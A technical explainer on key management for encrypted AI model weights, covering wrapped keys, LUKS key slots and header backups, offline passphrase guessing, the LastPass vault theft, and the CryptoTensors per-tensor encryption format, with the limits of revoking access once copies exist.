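# Revoking access to encrypted model weights: what key management can and cannot do once copies exist

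## Encryption keys, wrapped keys and what revocation can mean

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well and which determine what it can do. Companies that want to share this file with only some people usually encrypt it and give those people keys. Eventually they want to take a key back, because a contract has ended or an employee has left. Revocation means withdrawing a party's ability to decrypt. How much of that ability an owner can withdraw depends on what the party had the chance to copy beforehand.

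The size of a model's weight file is roughly the number of weights times the bytes used to store each one. At two bytes per weight, a common precision, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 GB and one with a trillion takes up 2 TB. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper on running models inside protected hardware, put the largest models of its time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. RAND (2024), in a study of how AI companies could protect weights from theft, estimated that frontier models reach terabytes and found this somewhat reassuring, since an owner can more easily notice someone moving so much data. This is less reassuring for a 64 GB file, which fits on a USB stick.

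Anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. RAND lists only two other things a thief would need. One is the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The other is the architecture, the layout of the network, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. Producing equivalent weights from scratch takes training data, algorithms and a great deal of computing, reportedly $78 million worth for GPT-4. An unencrypted weights file does not expire, and running it requires no contact with the owner. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, therefore recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and limiting access to authorised staff.

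### One data key, several wrapped copies

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and to decrypt. Write W for the weights, K for the key (typically 256 random bits) and C for the encrypted file. Then

C = Enc(K, W) and W = Dec(K, C).

K is the data key. Each party i has its own wrapping key, k_i, and beside C the store keeps a wrapped key for that party, Enc(k_i, K), which is the data key encrypted under k_i. To read the file, party i first computes K = Dec(k_i, Enc(k_i, K)) and then W = Dec(K, C). The owner wraps K separately for each party so that the store has an entry to remove when one of them leaves. If the owner gave K directly to everyone allowed in, there would be no such entry. Dworkin (2012), in the US standards institute's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, describes key wrapping as protecting the confidentiality and integrity of keys, and calls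 the wrapping key a "key-encryption key".

This layout long predates large AI models. *Cryptographic Message Syntax* (Housley, 2009) set it out as an internet standard for encrypted messages. The sender generates a random content key, encrypts the content once with it, encrypts, or wraps, the key separately for each recipient, and bundles the results together. The sender can wrap the content key under one recipient's public key, under a symmetric key that another already has, and under a key derived from a third's password. Disk encryption uses the same idea to let several passphrases open one volume.

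*Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Key Wrap Algorithm* (Schaad and Housley, 2002) describes a method that takes a key as n blocks of 64 bits and returns n + 1 blocks. The extra block makes room for an integrity check. A 256-bit data key is four blocks, so its wrapped form is only five blocks, or 40 bytes. The method mixes a fixed constant into the input for this check. If the constant does not reappear on unwrapping, the software must return an error and no key. This protects an honest recipient from using a corrupt key, but it also helps an attacker who is trying passphrases against a copied record, because the check confirms the right guess. The guessing happens offline, so no server can slow it down or block it.

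For a 64 GB file with three parties, the bare records total 120 bytes. Each kind of change involves the following work.

| Change | Wrapped keys | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a fourth party | 40 bytes added | untouched |
| Revoke one party by deleting its record | 40 bytes removed | untouched |
| Re-wrap K for a party with a new wrapping key | 40 bytes replaced | untouched |
| Re-encrypt under a new data key for the two parties who remain | 80 bytes written | 64 GB read and 64 GB written |

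Deleting a record touches about one byte for every 1.6 billion that re-encryption writes. Real formats add names and settings to each record, which makes the header (the part of the file that stores wrapped keys and settings) larger, but the difference is still enormous. Admitting someone does require access to K, because the owner has to unwrap it and wrap it again for the newcomer. Any existing party can also unwrap K and pass it to an outsider without writing a record.

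Avoiding re-encryption saves little time for a single file, since a machine that handles one gigabyte per second gets through 64 GB in about a minute. Re-encryption becomes burdensome when there are many files, members or replicas. In *On the Practicality of Cryptographically Enforcing Dynamic Access Control Policies*, Garrison, Shull and colleagues (2016) simulated encrypted cloud storage using access data from real organisations. They found that removing one user from one role in a moderately sized organisation can take hundreds or thousands of public-key-style encryptions. An owner of model weights has few files and probably few parties, so the burden is more likely to be sending terabytes of new ciphertext to every server that holds the old version.

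Wrapping also concentrates risk in the wrapping keys. Schaad and Housley warn that a compromised wrapping key may expose every key stored under it. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026), a review of cryptography that should survive quantum computers, considers AES Key Wrap with 256-bit wrapping keys still viable, provided owners look after those keys, replace them often and re-wrap periodically. In *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026), a design for small firms' cloud storage, a leaked data key exposes one stored object, while a leaked recipient key unwraps every data key. Losing one object is minor for a firm with thousands of documents, but a leaked data key is more serious for model weights because the one object may be the whole asset.

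### Three aims of revocation

An owner who says "revoke their access" may want to keep a party out of future versions, out of old data still in the store, or out of copies the party has already taken. Each goal needs a different measure, and only some of those measures are available.

Access is easiest to revoke for future versions. The owner encrypts the next version under a new data key and wraps that key for everyone except the former holder, meaning the party whose access has ended and who may have kept copies. Researchers call this approach lazy revocation. In the file-sharing system of *Anonymous and confidential file sharing over untrusted clouds* (2019), an administrator removes a user from the access lists, but the software waits until someone next publishes to the group before it generates a new key and wraps it for the remaining users. The removed user can still read each old file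 until someone next writes to it. *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) gets a similar result by chaining key versions, so that an authorised user can compute every earlier version from the current one, but a revoked user cannot compute any later one.

Lazy revocation suits weights less well than documents that people keep editing, because developers tend to publish the next model as a new file and leave the finished one unchanged. If nobody writes to the old file again, the former holder never loses access to it.

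To protect old data still in the store, the owner has to act now. Deleting the party's wrapped key is enough if the party kept only its wrapping key. If the party saved K, the owner must re-encrypt the data, replacing C with a new C' under a new data key. The 2016 storage system offers this as active revocation, in which the software re-encrypts the affected files immediately. Changing a recipient's key without re-encrypting protects only new objects. In *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management*, new objects use the new recipient key and existing objects stay under the old one. The firm re-encrypts nothing, but anyone who obtained the old secret key can still open every existing object they can reach. Garrison and colleagues criticise an earlier scheme for a related flaw: it checks readers against a revocation list but ignores revoked users who reuse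 cached key material. Their own constructions still use lazy re-encryption to reduce overhead.

For copies already taken, *Secure Personal Content Networking over Untrusted Devices* (2015) assumes that a revoked user has read and copied everything, and accepts that they will go on reading it. The paper also describes a stricter procedure in which the owner generates new keys, invalidates cached files, removes replicas from the participating devices and re-encrypts everything, but this only works on devices that cooperate and cannot reach a copy on a drive stored offline. *A Patient-Centric Blockchain Framework for Secure Electronic Health Record Management* (2025) describes the same limit. When a patient revokes a doctor's permission, later requests for the record's details fail, but a doctor who has already downloaded the record keeps it. The paper calls this "fundamental to cryptographic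 access control" and says patients should be told.

A copy of model weights stays as capable as it was on the day someone took it, though better models may overtake it. A medical record, by contrast, keeps changing, so a doctor who loses access to new entries ends up with an outdated copy.

### What a former holder may have kept

Decryption takes the key K and the ciphertext C and returns the weights W. The result is the same at any time and on any computer with the right software. The wrapped key, Enc(k_i, K), is used only to deliver K and is not an input to decryption. A former holder who already has K and C can therefore still recover the weights after the owner deletes the wrapped key from the store. Re-encrypting the weights does not prevent this either, because it puts a new ciphertext C' in the store but leaves the old C on the former holder's disk.

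A former holder can therefore still recover the weights with any one of three sets: the plaintext weights; the data key and the encrypted weights; or the wrapping key (or the passphrase behind it), the old wrapped key and the encrypted weights. Someone with only part of a set would have to find the missing piece.

| What the former holder kept | After the owner deletes the record | After the owner also re-encrypts the store |
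|---|---|---|
| Passphrase or wrapping key | Cannot decrypt, unless an old copy of the record turns up and C is still within reach | Cannot decrypt what is in the store |
| Old wrapped key | Cannot decrypt, unless offline guessing finds a passphrase and C is still within reach | Cannot decrypt what is in the store |
| Wrapping key and old wrapped key | Recovers K; decrypts if C is still within reach | Recovers K, which does not fit C' |
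| Data key | Decrypts if C is still within reach | Cannot decrypt what is in the store |
| Encrypted weights | Cannot decrypt | Cannot decrypt |
| Wrapping key and encrypted weights | Cannot decrypt, unless an old copy of the record turns up | Same |
| Wrapping key, old wrapped key and encrypted weights | Decrypts | Decrypts |
| Data key and encrypted weights | Decrypts | Decrypts |
| Plaintext weights | Has the model | Has the model |

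Whether the former holder kept the old wrapped key often depends on file layout. Housley's format normally packages the wrapped keys and the encrypted content as one object. A former holder who saved that object also saved their own wrapped key, perhaps without knowing it, and the owner's later deletion affects only the owner's copy. The owner's backups can cause the same problem, because an old snapshot of the store may contain both the deleted wrapped key and the old C.

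An owner can disable a copy already taken only if the taker has just the encrypted weights, C, and the key that decrypts them, K, has never left the owner's control. Destroying every copy of K, known as cryptographic erase, then makes all copies of C unreadable at once, wherever they are. It also locks out the owner, and it fails if even one copy of K survives.

Many revoked parties never kept K. Software usually holds the data key in memory for a session and then discards it, so deleting a record will stop an honest party, and most careless ones. But the owner cannot check whether a party kept K, which is only 32 bytes long and can be copied without leaving a mark on the original. Building a revocation check into the official decryption software does not help much either, because a former holder with K and C can use other software without the check.

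### Why running a model needs plaintext weights

Ordinary inference, which means running a trained model on new input, requires unencrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that it consists of operations such as matrix multiplication on the inputs and the weights, and that these operations need the actual values. Multiplying encrypted numbers in the usual way gives nonsense. So the weights have to be unencrypted in some machine's memory whenever the model runs, and whoever fully controls that machine can copy them.

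Homomorphic encryption is the exception, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted values and produce an encrypted result without decrypting anything. If the weights were encrypted under the owner's key, the model's outputs would be too, and the owner could end someone's access by refusing to decrypt any more of them. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and performance that AI inference requires, so they treated full decryption as unavoidable.

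The effect of revocation therefore depends on whose machine runs the model. If customers send prompts to the owner's server, they never receive K, C or W, so closing their account ends their use of the model. A customer who runs the model on their own servers has the plaintext weights in memory they administer, and could keep a copy. Attested hardware, which obtains the key only after proving what software it is running, is meant to let customers run the model on their own servers without being able to read its weights.

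## LUKS: one disk volume, several passphrases

LUKS, short for Linux Unified Key Setup, is the usual format for encrypted disks on Linux. It lets several people open the same volume, each with their own passphrase, and lets the owner remove one passphrase without affecting the others. A team could keep model weights on such a volume. LUKS applies the wrapping scheme to a single disk, and the disk's header holds a wrapped copy of the data key for each passphrase. The LUKS term for the data key is "volume key", or "master key" in older documents.

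The LUKS format has two versions. *LUKS1 On-Disk Format Specification* (Fruhwirth, 2018) describes the first, which dates from 2005. *LUKS2 On-Disk Format Specification* (Brož, 2022) describes the second, which keeps most of the original ideas and adds stronger protection against passphrase guessing.

### How a passphrase opens the volume

LUKS stores each wrapped key in a key slot, along with the settings needed to unwrap it. Opening a LUKS1 volume takes six steps.

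1. The user types a passphrase, and the software reads the settings of the first active slot. They include a salt, which is a random 32-byte value that does not need to be secret.
2. The software feeds the passphrase and the salt into a deliberately slow key derivation function, which produces a wrapping key. LUKS1 uses one called PBKDF2, which runs a hash function over and over. (A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can practically reverse.)
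3. With the wrapping key, the software decrypts the contents of the slot.
4. The decrypted contents consist of 4,000 pieces, which the software merges into one candidate for the volume key.
5. The software hashes the candidate and compares the result with a checksum in the header. If they match, the passphrase was right. If they differ, the software tries the next active slot.
6. The software passes the volume key to the part of the operating system that handles disk encryption, which then decrypts sectors as programs read them.

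The salt prevents an attacker from computing the wrapping keys for millions of common passphrases once and reusing the list on every disk. The slow derivation takes perhaps a second or two per slot for a legitimate user, but an attacker has to repeat the same work for every guess.

LUKS1 has eight slots, so at most eight different passphrases can open a volume. In LUKS2 the size of the header sets the limit, but Brož notes that the reference implementation allows only 32 slots. Its source file *luks2.h* sets the same maximum. This implementation is cryptsetup, the standard program for managing LUKS volumes. Several people can share one passphrase, but the owner then cannot revoke just one person's access. LUKS therefore suits a small team better than a company with hundreds of customers.

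To add a passphrase, a user first unlocks the volume key with an existing one. The software then picks a new salt, derives a wrapping key from the new passphrase, wraps the volume key with it, and writes the result into a free slot. To remove a passphrase, the software overwrites the slot's contents and marks the slot as free. To change a passphrase, it recovers the volume key, wraps it under the new passphrase, and wipes the old slot. All three operations leave the volume key and the encrypted data unchanged.

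Removing a passphrase does not, in principle, require knowing one, because overwriting data does not require decrypting it. Brož lists removal among the changes the format intentionally permits without access to the user's data. Anyone who can write to the header can therefore lock everybody out. According to the cryptsetup manual, removing the last passphrase makes the volume permanently inaccessible. This amounts to cryptographic erase if nobody has another copy of the header or the volume key.

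### Removing Ben

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi share a volume holding 64 GB of weights. Its volume key is 32 bytes long, and their passphrases occupy slots 0, 1 and 2. A LUKS1 slot has no field for a person's name, so Ana keeps her own note that slot 1 is Ben's.

When Ben leaves the company, Ana removes his passphrase. The software overwrites the 128,000 bytes in slot 1; the weights file is 500,000 times that size. Ana and Chi can still use their old passphrases. If Ben now types his, the software combines it with the salt of each remaining slot, gets a wrong candidate both times and rejects the passphrase.

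According to the cryptsetup manual, the operation removes only the key in one slot and does not wipe any encrypted data. Ana has shut Ben out if he could get the volume key only from slot 1 and the slot's old contents can no longer be recovered.

### Why LUKS spreads a key over 4,000 stripes

The standard key-wrapping method described earlier turns a 32-byte key into a 40-byte record. LUKS uses 128,000 bytes because Fruhwirth wanted users to be able to delete a wrapped key reliably. When a hard disk sector is wearing out, the disk's firmware copies its contents to a spare sector and redirects all later reads and writes there. The old sector keeps its data, but ordinary software can no longer overwrite it. A 40-byte record fits into one sector, so a single replacement could leave a complete wrapped key for a forensic laboratory to find.

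Fruhwirth's answer is the anti-forensic splitter, which turns the volume key into many stripes that are useless unless someone has all of them. Let D be the volume key and n the number of stripes, each as long as D. The software picks the stripes s₁ to sₙ₋₁ at random and computes

d₀ = 0

dₖ = H(dₖ₋₁ ⊕ sₖ), for k = 1 to n − 1

sₙ = dₙ₋₁ ⊕ D.

H is a hash function. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, which compares two strings bit by bit and returns 1 wherever they differ. Applying it twice with the same string restores the original, so the software can recover the key by recomputing dₙ₋₁ from the first n − 1 stripes:

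D = dₙ₋₁ ⊕ sₙ.

In LUKS, n is 4,000. The software encrypts all the stripes under the wrapping key before it writes them to the slot.

*TKS1* (Fruhwirth, 2009), an earlier paper on the design, explains that the hash spreads damage from one bit of a stripe to other bits of the key. If the software only combined the stripes with exclusive or, recovery would still require every stripe, but a damaged bit in one stripe would spoil only the matching bit of the key. The hash does not cover the last stripe, because the software has to choose that stripe so that the result equals D, and nobody can choose a hash's output. Fruhwirth therefore advises leaving the last stripe out when calculating the odds of destruction.

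LUKS1 spreads damage less thoroughly than Fruhwirth intended. It hashes each stripe in separate blocks (20 bytes long with the original hash function), so damage to one block does not spread to the others. He attributes this to an error in his implementation, which the specification then adopted as the standard.

To see how the splitter helps deletion, suppose each stripe has a 99.9% chance of surviving Ana's attempt to wipe it, independently of the others. This is a very poor wipe, and a key stored in one piece would almost certainly survive it. The chance that all 4,000 stripes survive is

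0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018.

The wipe therefore destroys the key about 98 times out of 100, even though it fails on nearly every stripe.

That result assumes that stripes survive independently, which is only partly true on real disks. A 512-byte sector holds sixteen 32-byte stripes, and firmware moves the whole sector at once. Ben's slot takes up 250 sectors. If each sector independently survives with probability 0.999, the chance that all of them survive is about 0.78, which is much less reassuring. But hard disks usually replace only a few sectors, and overwriting works on the rest. If each sector had a 90% chance of surviving, which is still far higher than is realistic for a hard disk, all 250 would survive about four times in a trillion.

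In *TKS1*, Fruhwirth derived the number of stripes from a target: the key should be no more likely to survive than an attacker is to guess it at the first attempt. If p is the chance that wiping destroys any given bit, k the length of the key in bits and l the number of stripes, then

(1 − p)^(lk) = (1/2)^k, so l = −ln 2 / ln(1 − p).

The key length cancels out. A 1% chance of destroying each bit requires about 69 stripes, and a 0.01% chance requires about 6,931. The 4,000 stripes in LUKS meet the target if wiping has at least a 0.017% chance of destroying each bit, again assuming that bits survive independently.

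### Old headers and old flash blocks

The splitter does not protect the key once someone has copied the slot. A copy made before the wipe contains all 4,000 stripes in the right order, and using more stripes would only make the copied file larger. The whole header is about 4 MB in Brož's example, so copying it is quick.

Owners have good reason to make such copies themselves, because losing the header means losing the volume. Cryptsetup's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that most questions on the project's mailing list come from people who damaged their headers. It tells users to keep a current backup, and the software has a command for making one. But according to the cryptsetup manual, a backup together with any passphrase that was valid when it was made can still decrypt the data, even after the owner changes or removes that passphrase. An owner who wants to erase a volume by wiping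 its header must also securely erase every backup of the header, or overwrite the encrypted data.

In a mailing-list exchange, a user asked whether a disgruntled former system administrator might have changed the passphrase on someone's disk, and whether an earlier header backup would protect against that. Kjörling (2017) replied in *LUKS header recovery attempt, bruteforce detection of AF-keyslot bit errors* that it would, provided the master key had not changed in the meantime. He knew of no way to stop an old header from working other than changing the master key. So if Ana deletes Ben's slot, he can get back in with a header backup he made earlier, just as she could with hers if he deleted her slot out of spite.

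Flash storage, including the solid-state drives (SSDs) in most current computers, can keep an old slot even if nobody copied it. Flash chips cannot overwrite data in place, so the drive's controller writes the new data to a fresh location, marks the old one as stale and erases it later. When Ana's software overwrites slot 1, the controller may put the new bytes elsewhere and leave all 4,000 of Ben's stripes on the chips. The stripes were written together and will probably survive or disappear together, so the calculation that assumed independent stripes no longer applies.

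Brož writes that the splitter is "no longer much effective on modern storage devices" and that LUKS2 keeps it mainly for compatibility. The older cryptsetup FAQ warns that it is unclear how to get the full set of security features on flash drives. To exploit stale data, Ben would need the drive itself and a way to read its chips directly, so this matters most when a company loses, sells or throws out a drive.

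### Four things Ben might have kept

If Ben kept only his passphrase, removing it is enough to revoke his access, unless he can get an old copy of the header, for example from the company's backups or from stale flash blocks.

If Ben kept his passphrase and an old header, he can recover the volume key at home. To get the weights he also needs the encrypted sectors, perhaps through an account he still has on the storage server or by getting hold of the disk. He does not have to restore the old header to the disk, since LUKS accepts a header stored in a separate file. Re-encrypting the volume with a new volume key prevents this, because his header yields only the old one.

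Ben might also have the volume key. Anyone with full administrative rights on a machine where the volume is open can get it, because the operating system needs the key in memory to decrypt sectors. Brož points out that the checksum of the volume key can remain in the header after a slot is deleted, so someone with a copy of the key can still verify it and open the device. Here too, re-encrypting the volume protects only the data Ben has not yet copied.

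A full disk image contains the old header and the encrypted weights in one file. Ben can open it with his passphrase at any time, even after the volume at work is re-encrypted.

Suppose a company prepares one encrypted volume of weights and clones it to twenty servers. The cryptsetup FAQ warns strongly against this because every clone has the same master key, and changing the passphrases doesn't change it. An administrator of one server can therefore decrypt the volumes of all the others. To shut out a former administrator, the company would have to re-encrypt all twenty volumes, because his key would still open any it missed.

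### Re-encrypting the whole volume

Cryptographers have designed forms of re-encryption that take less work, but LUKS2 reads and rewrites every sector. It can do this while the volume is in use. The software generates a new volume key and works through the disk block by block. For each block, it saves recovery data in case of a power cut, writes the block under the new key and records its progress in the header. In one mode the recovery data is a full copy of the old block, so the software writes everything twice.

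Until re-encryption finishes, part of the disk remains under the old key, and Ben can read that part if he has the key and access to the disk. Brož tells users not to leave re-encryption unfinished. On flash storage, old sectors may remain even after it finishes. An owner concerned about this can write the newly encrypted weights to a different drive and physically destroy the old one.

Re-encryption alone does not shut out someone who knows a working passphrase. The software wraps the new volume key under each passphrase it carries over, so if Ben's is among them, he can get the new key. Ana has to remove Ben's passphrase and replace any that an outsider has learned, such as Chi's if Ben once watched her type it.

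The cryptsetup manual tells users recovering from a leak to change the passphrase before re-encrypting, to avoid leaking the new volume key. If Ana re-encrypted first, the new header would for a while contain the new key wrapped under a passphrase Ben knows. He could copy that header and use the passphrase to recover the key. Ana could not change the passphrase partway through, because LUKS2 does not allow changes to key slots during re-encryption.

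Once Ana has finished, her own old header backups are useless as well, since they contain only the old volume key. She needs to make a new backup.

### The cost of guessing a passphrase offline

Someone who copies the header but knows no passphrase can try to guess one offline. The header has everything needed to check a guess: the salt, the derivation settings, the wrapped key and the checksum. The attacker does not need the weights until a guess succeeds.

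Let N be the number of possible passphrases, t the time one guess takes on a single machine, and m the number of such machines the attacker has. Trying every passphrase takes about N × t / m, and on average the attacker succeeds halfway through. The owner can raise t by choosing a slower key derivation function and N by choosing the passphrase from a larger set.

Fruhwirth estimates that English text carries about 1.2 bits of uncertainty per character, where each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities. A ten-letter word then has about 12 bits, or some 4,000 possibilities. Thirteen random characters from a set of 64 have 78 bits. At one second per guess, trying every possibility takes roughly this long:

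| Passphrase | Possibilities | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-letter English word | 2¹² | about an hour | about a second |
| English sentence of 40 characters | 2⁴⁸ | 9 million years | 9 years |
| 13 random characters | 2⁷⁸ | 10 million billion years | 10 billion years |

The estimate for the sentence assumes that its owner made it up. Attackers would guess a line from a song much sooner, because they try known phrases first.

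Making the derivation ten times slower makes the attack take ten times longer, but it slows every legitimate login by the same factor. Adding one random character from the same set of 64 makes the attack take 64 times longer and requires only one more keystroke from the user. Slow derivation is useful for passphrases of moderate strength, but it cannot protect a dictionary word and adds little to the security of a long random passphrase.

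PBKDF2 also needs very little memory, so an attacker can run many guesses in parallel on cheap specialised chips. LUKS2 therefore supports Argon2, a derivation function that uses a set amount of memory for each guess. One slot in Brož's example uses about 236 MB, so running a million guesses at once would take about 236 TB. But each slot has its own settings, and another slot in the example still uses PBKDF2, with about 1.8 million iterations.

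The attacker only has to break one slot. If Ana and Ben chose strong passphrases and Chi chose her dog's name, the attacker can guess Chi's passphrase and recover the volume key that all three share. If the attacker has a copy of the header from before Ana deleted a slot last year, they can still attack that slot in the copy. LUKS also accepts a key file in place of a passphrase. A file of 32 random bytes is infeasible to guess, but someone has to store it safely.

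### The 2022 theft of LastPass vaults

In 2022 an attacker obtained a very large collection of passphrase-protected data from LastPass, a password manager. LastPass stores each customer's passwords on its servers in an encrypted vault, and the customer's device derives the vault's key from a master password. In December the company disclosed that the attacker had copied a backup of customer vault data. Usernames, passwords and notes in the vaults were encrypted with 256-bit AES, but website addresses were not, so the attacker could see which customers used cryptocurrency exchanges and whose master passwords were therefore worth trying to guess. The attacker also took customers' names, email addresses, billing addresses and phone numbers.

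LastPass said that it used 100,100 iterations of PBKDF2 and had required master passwords of at least twelve characters since 2018. It said that guessing a master password would take millions of years with those default settings. But the security researcher Wladimir Palant pointed out that many older accounts still had 5,000 iterations, and some customers reported finding 500 or even 1. Compared with the default, each guess takes about a twentieth of the work at 5,000 iterations and about a hundred-thousandth at one. LastPass later raised its default to 600,000, which protected the vaults on its own servers.

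When a LastPass customer changed their master password after the theft, LastPass's copy of the vault was re-encrypted, but the attacker's copy still opened with the old password, at the old number of iterations. This differs slightly from Ana's situation because LastPass derived the vault's key directly from the master password, so changing the password re-encrypted the contents as well. As in Ana's case, though, the change had no effect on the stolen copy.

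Many victims had stored a cryptocurrency seed phrase, the list of words that controls a wallet, in their vault. In September 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs reported that researchers had linked thefts of more than $35 million from over 150 people to the stolen vaults. In a March 2025 court complaint, US prosecutors traced the theft of about $150 million in cryptocurrency from a single victim in January 2024 to data stolen from an online password manager in 2022. Krebs identified the password manager as LastPass. In December 2025 TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, said it had traced more than $35 million in stolen funds, including about $7 million from a wave of thefts it identified in September 2025. These sums may overlap.

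The evidence for the link is mostly circumstantial, such as victims who had kept their seed phrases in LastPass and had no other sign of a break-in. The UK's data protection regulator, which fined LastPass about £1.2 million in December 2025, said it had found no evidence that the attacker had decrypted customers' passwords. But offline guessing would leave no trace in LastPass's records.

Customers who acted quickly could still make their stolen vaults worthless by changing the passwords stored inside and moving their cryptocurrency to a wallet with a new seed phrase. An owner of stolen model weights has no equivalent step.

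## CryptoTensors: a weight file with a key for every tensor

LUKS encrypts a disk, so a weights file loses its protection once someone copies it off an unlocked volume. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format that encrypts the weights inside the file, so they stay encrypted wherever the file is sent, even on a public download site. The format is intended for organisations that adapt open models using private medical, legal or financial data and cannot afford elaborate infrastructure to protect the result. An open-source library, also called CryptoTensors, implements the format, and its code includes some details that the paper omits.

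### Tensors and the Safetensors file

A model's weights are a collection of tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as lists or tables. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 707 tensors, with 11 in each of its 64 layers and three outside the layers. Zhu and colleagues ran their detailed timings on a tensor with 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns, which takes up about 300 MB.

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, a common format for publishing weights. Hugging Face, which runs a large site for sharing models, introduced Safetensors because opening an older kind of weights file could run malicious code. A Safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, which is readable text that lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position. The tensors' values follow the header. A program can look up a tensor's position and load only the tensors it needs.

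CryptoTensors encrypts the tensors but leaves the header readable, so programs can find a tensor without decrypting the whole file. The tensor names and shapes in the header reveal much of the model's architecture, which RAND listed among the things a thief would need. The library's CryptoTensors documentation claims that the master key encrypts the entire header, but the code reads the header as plain text before it has any key.

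### Saving a model

Wⱼ is the j-th tensor, Kⱼ is its data key, and M is the key that wraps all the data keys. Zhu and colleagues call M the master key, whereas in older LUKS usage the master key encrypts the data itself. Saving an encrypted model takes five steps.

1. For each tensor, the software generates a random data key Kⱼ.
2. It encrypts the tensor: Cⱼ = Enc(Kⱼ, Wⱼ).
3. It wraps the data key: Rⱼ = Enc(M, Kⱼ).
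4. It writes every Rⱼ into the header, together with a note of where to find M and the owner's rules for releasing it.
5. It signs the header with the owner's private signing key, so that anyone with the matching public key can detect changes.

The encryption method, AES-GCM, also produces a 16-byte tag for each tensor, which exposes any tampering with the encrypted data. The software stores these tags in the header. An encrypted tensor is as long as the original, so every tensor keeps its position. An ordinary Safetensors program can open the file but gets meaningless numbers.

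With separate keys and tags, a program can decrypt and check one tensor without reading the others. Separate keys also keep software from encrypting two tensors with the same key and starting value, which would make AES-GCM insecure. A leaked data key exposes only one tensor. But per-tensor keys do not separate one customer from another, because anyone with M can unwrap every key.

### Loading it

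The loader, the software that reads the file into memory, first looks in the header for key information. If it finds none, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors. Otherwise it fetches the public key, checks the signature, and then evaluates the local policy, a set of rules in the header about where the model may run.

Next, the loader needs M. The header can direct it to a local file, a web address or a key broker, a service that checks conditions before releasing a key. If the header specifies a broker, the loader sends it the header and measurements of the machine, such as a device identifier. The broker checks the signature, applies the header's second set of rules, called the remote policy, and returns M if the machine passes. The loader can then compute Kⱼ = Dec(M, Rⱼ) and Wⱼ = Dec(Kⱼ, Cⱼ). It decrypts each tensor when a program first asks for it and keeps the plaintext in memory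 for later requests.

A customer with M can avoid the local policy check by using a different loader. The check is weaker still in version 0.2.3 of the CryptoTensors library, which obtains M before it evaluates the policy and gives the policy an empty input, with no information about the machine. The library also unwraps every data key when it opens the file, although it decrypts the tensors only on request.

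### Tests on six Qwen3 models

Zhu and colleagues tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, using a server with 512 GB of memory and a conventional hard disk. They compared ordinary Safetensors files with files in which they had encrypted every tensor, and averaged each measurement over 20 runs. The table shows saving times for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and loading times and speeds for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

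| Model | Tensors | Header growth | Saving: plain, encrypted | Loading: plain, encrypted | Tokens per second: plain, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 311 | 75.76 KB | 2.1 s, 3.4 s | 1.2 s, 2.7 s | 23.2, 22.0 |
| 1.7B | 311 | 76.16 KB | 5.1 s, 8.8 s | 1.8 s, 4.7 s | 22.4, 22.5 |
| 4B | 398 | 97.73 KB | 11.5 s, 18.3 s | 2.6 s, 10.6 s | 21.9, 22.0 |
| 8B | 399 | 98.77 KB | 24.2 s, 37.7 s | 4.6 s, 25.6 s | 22.0, 22.3 |
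| 14B | 443 | 110.68 KB | 36.3 s, 70.2 s | 9.6 s, 50.2 s | 15.6, 16.1 |
| 32B | 707 | 178.46 KB | 76.9 s, 150.4 s | 21.2 s, 107.7 s | 10.3, 10.4 |

Each encrypted tensor adds about a quarter of a kilobyte to the header. For the largest model, whose weights total about 65 GB, the added data comes to roughly three bytes per million bytes of weights. The library's newer version of the format divides tensors into 2 MB chunks and stores a tag for each chunk. A 65 GB model would have about 31,000 tags, and its header would grow by roughly 800 KB, which is still tiny compared with the weights.

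With encryption, saving the 32B model takes about twice as long and loading it takes about five times as long. Inference speed hardly changes, because inference uses the plaintext copy in memory. In vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, encryption increased the 32B model's loading time from 7.6 to 111.9 seconds, but its inference speed stayed at about 43 tokens per second. The paper gives the average slowdown in vLLM loading as about eight times, although the ratios of its own measurements average about thirteen.

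Most of the delay comes from copying data in memory. When Zhu and colleagues saved the 300 MB tensor, encryption added 0.21 seconds, with 0.17 spent copying the data and 0.05 encrypting it. Loading the same tensor in PyTorch took 0.41 seconds, with 0.19 spent copying the encrypted data, 0.17 turning the result into a Python object and 0.06 decrypting. At that rate, decrypting the full 65 GB model would take about 12 seconds, but the encrypted model took 86 seconds longer to load in Transformers than the plain one. The copies also briefly raised memory use for the 300 MB tensor to nearly 900 MB.

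The current library probably does better than the prototype. According to its CryptoTensors documentation, PyTorch and NumPy can now use the decrypted data without an extra copy.

The tests may also exaggerate the relative slowdown from encryption on a first load. A conventional hard disk reads perhaps 250 MB per second, so reading 65 GB would take more than four minutes. The measured loading times were much shorter, which suggests that the operating system still had the files in memory from earlier runs. When a server reads the weights from a slow disk, encryption accounts for a smaller share of the total loading time.

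### Encrypting only some tensors

An owner can reduce this overhead by encrypting only some of the tensors. Zhu and colleagues tested this on random selections of Qwen3-8B's 399 tensors and found that encrypting 10% of them made saving the model take about 5% longer. They suggest encrypting only the proprietary or fine-tuned parts of a model, and cite research indicating that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of a model's predictive power.

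The experiment measured time and memory, but not whether someone could repair the model without the encrypted tensors. If the owner started from an open model, a thief can replace the encrypted tensors with the original ones. The repaired model works but lacks some of the owner's changes, which the owner may find acceptable if the encryption covers every tensor they changed. A model trained from scratch has no public original, but a thief might still be able to retrain the missing tensors for much less than the cost of training the whole model. Partial encryption also limits revocation, since anyone who has downloaded the file can read the unencrypted tensors without a key.

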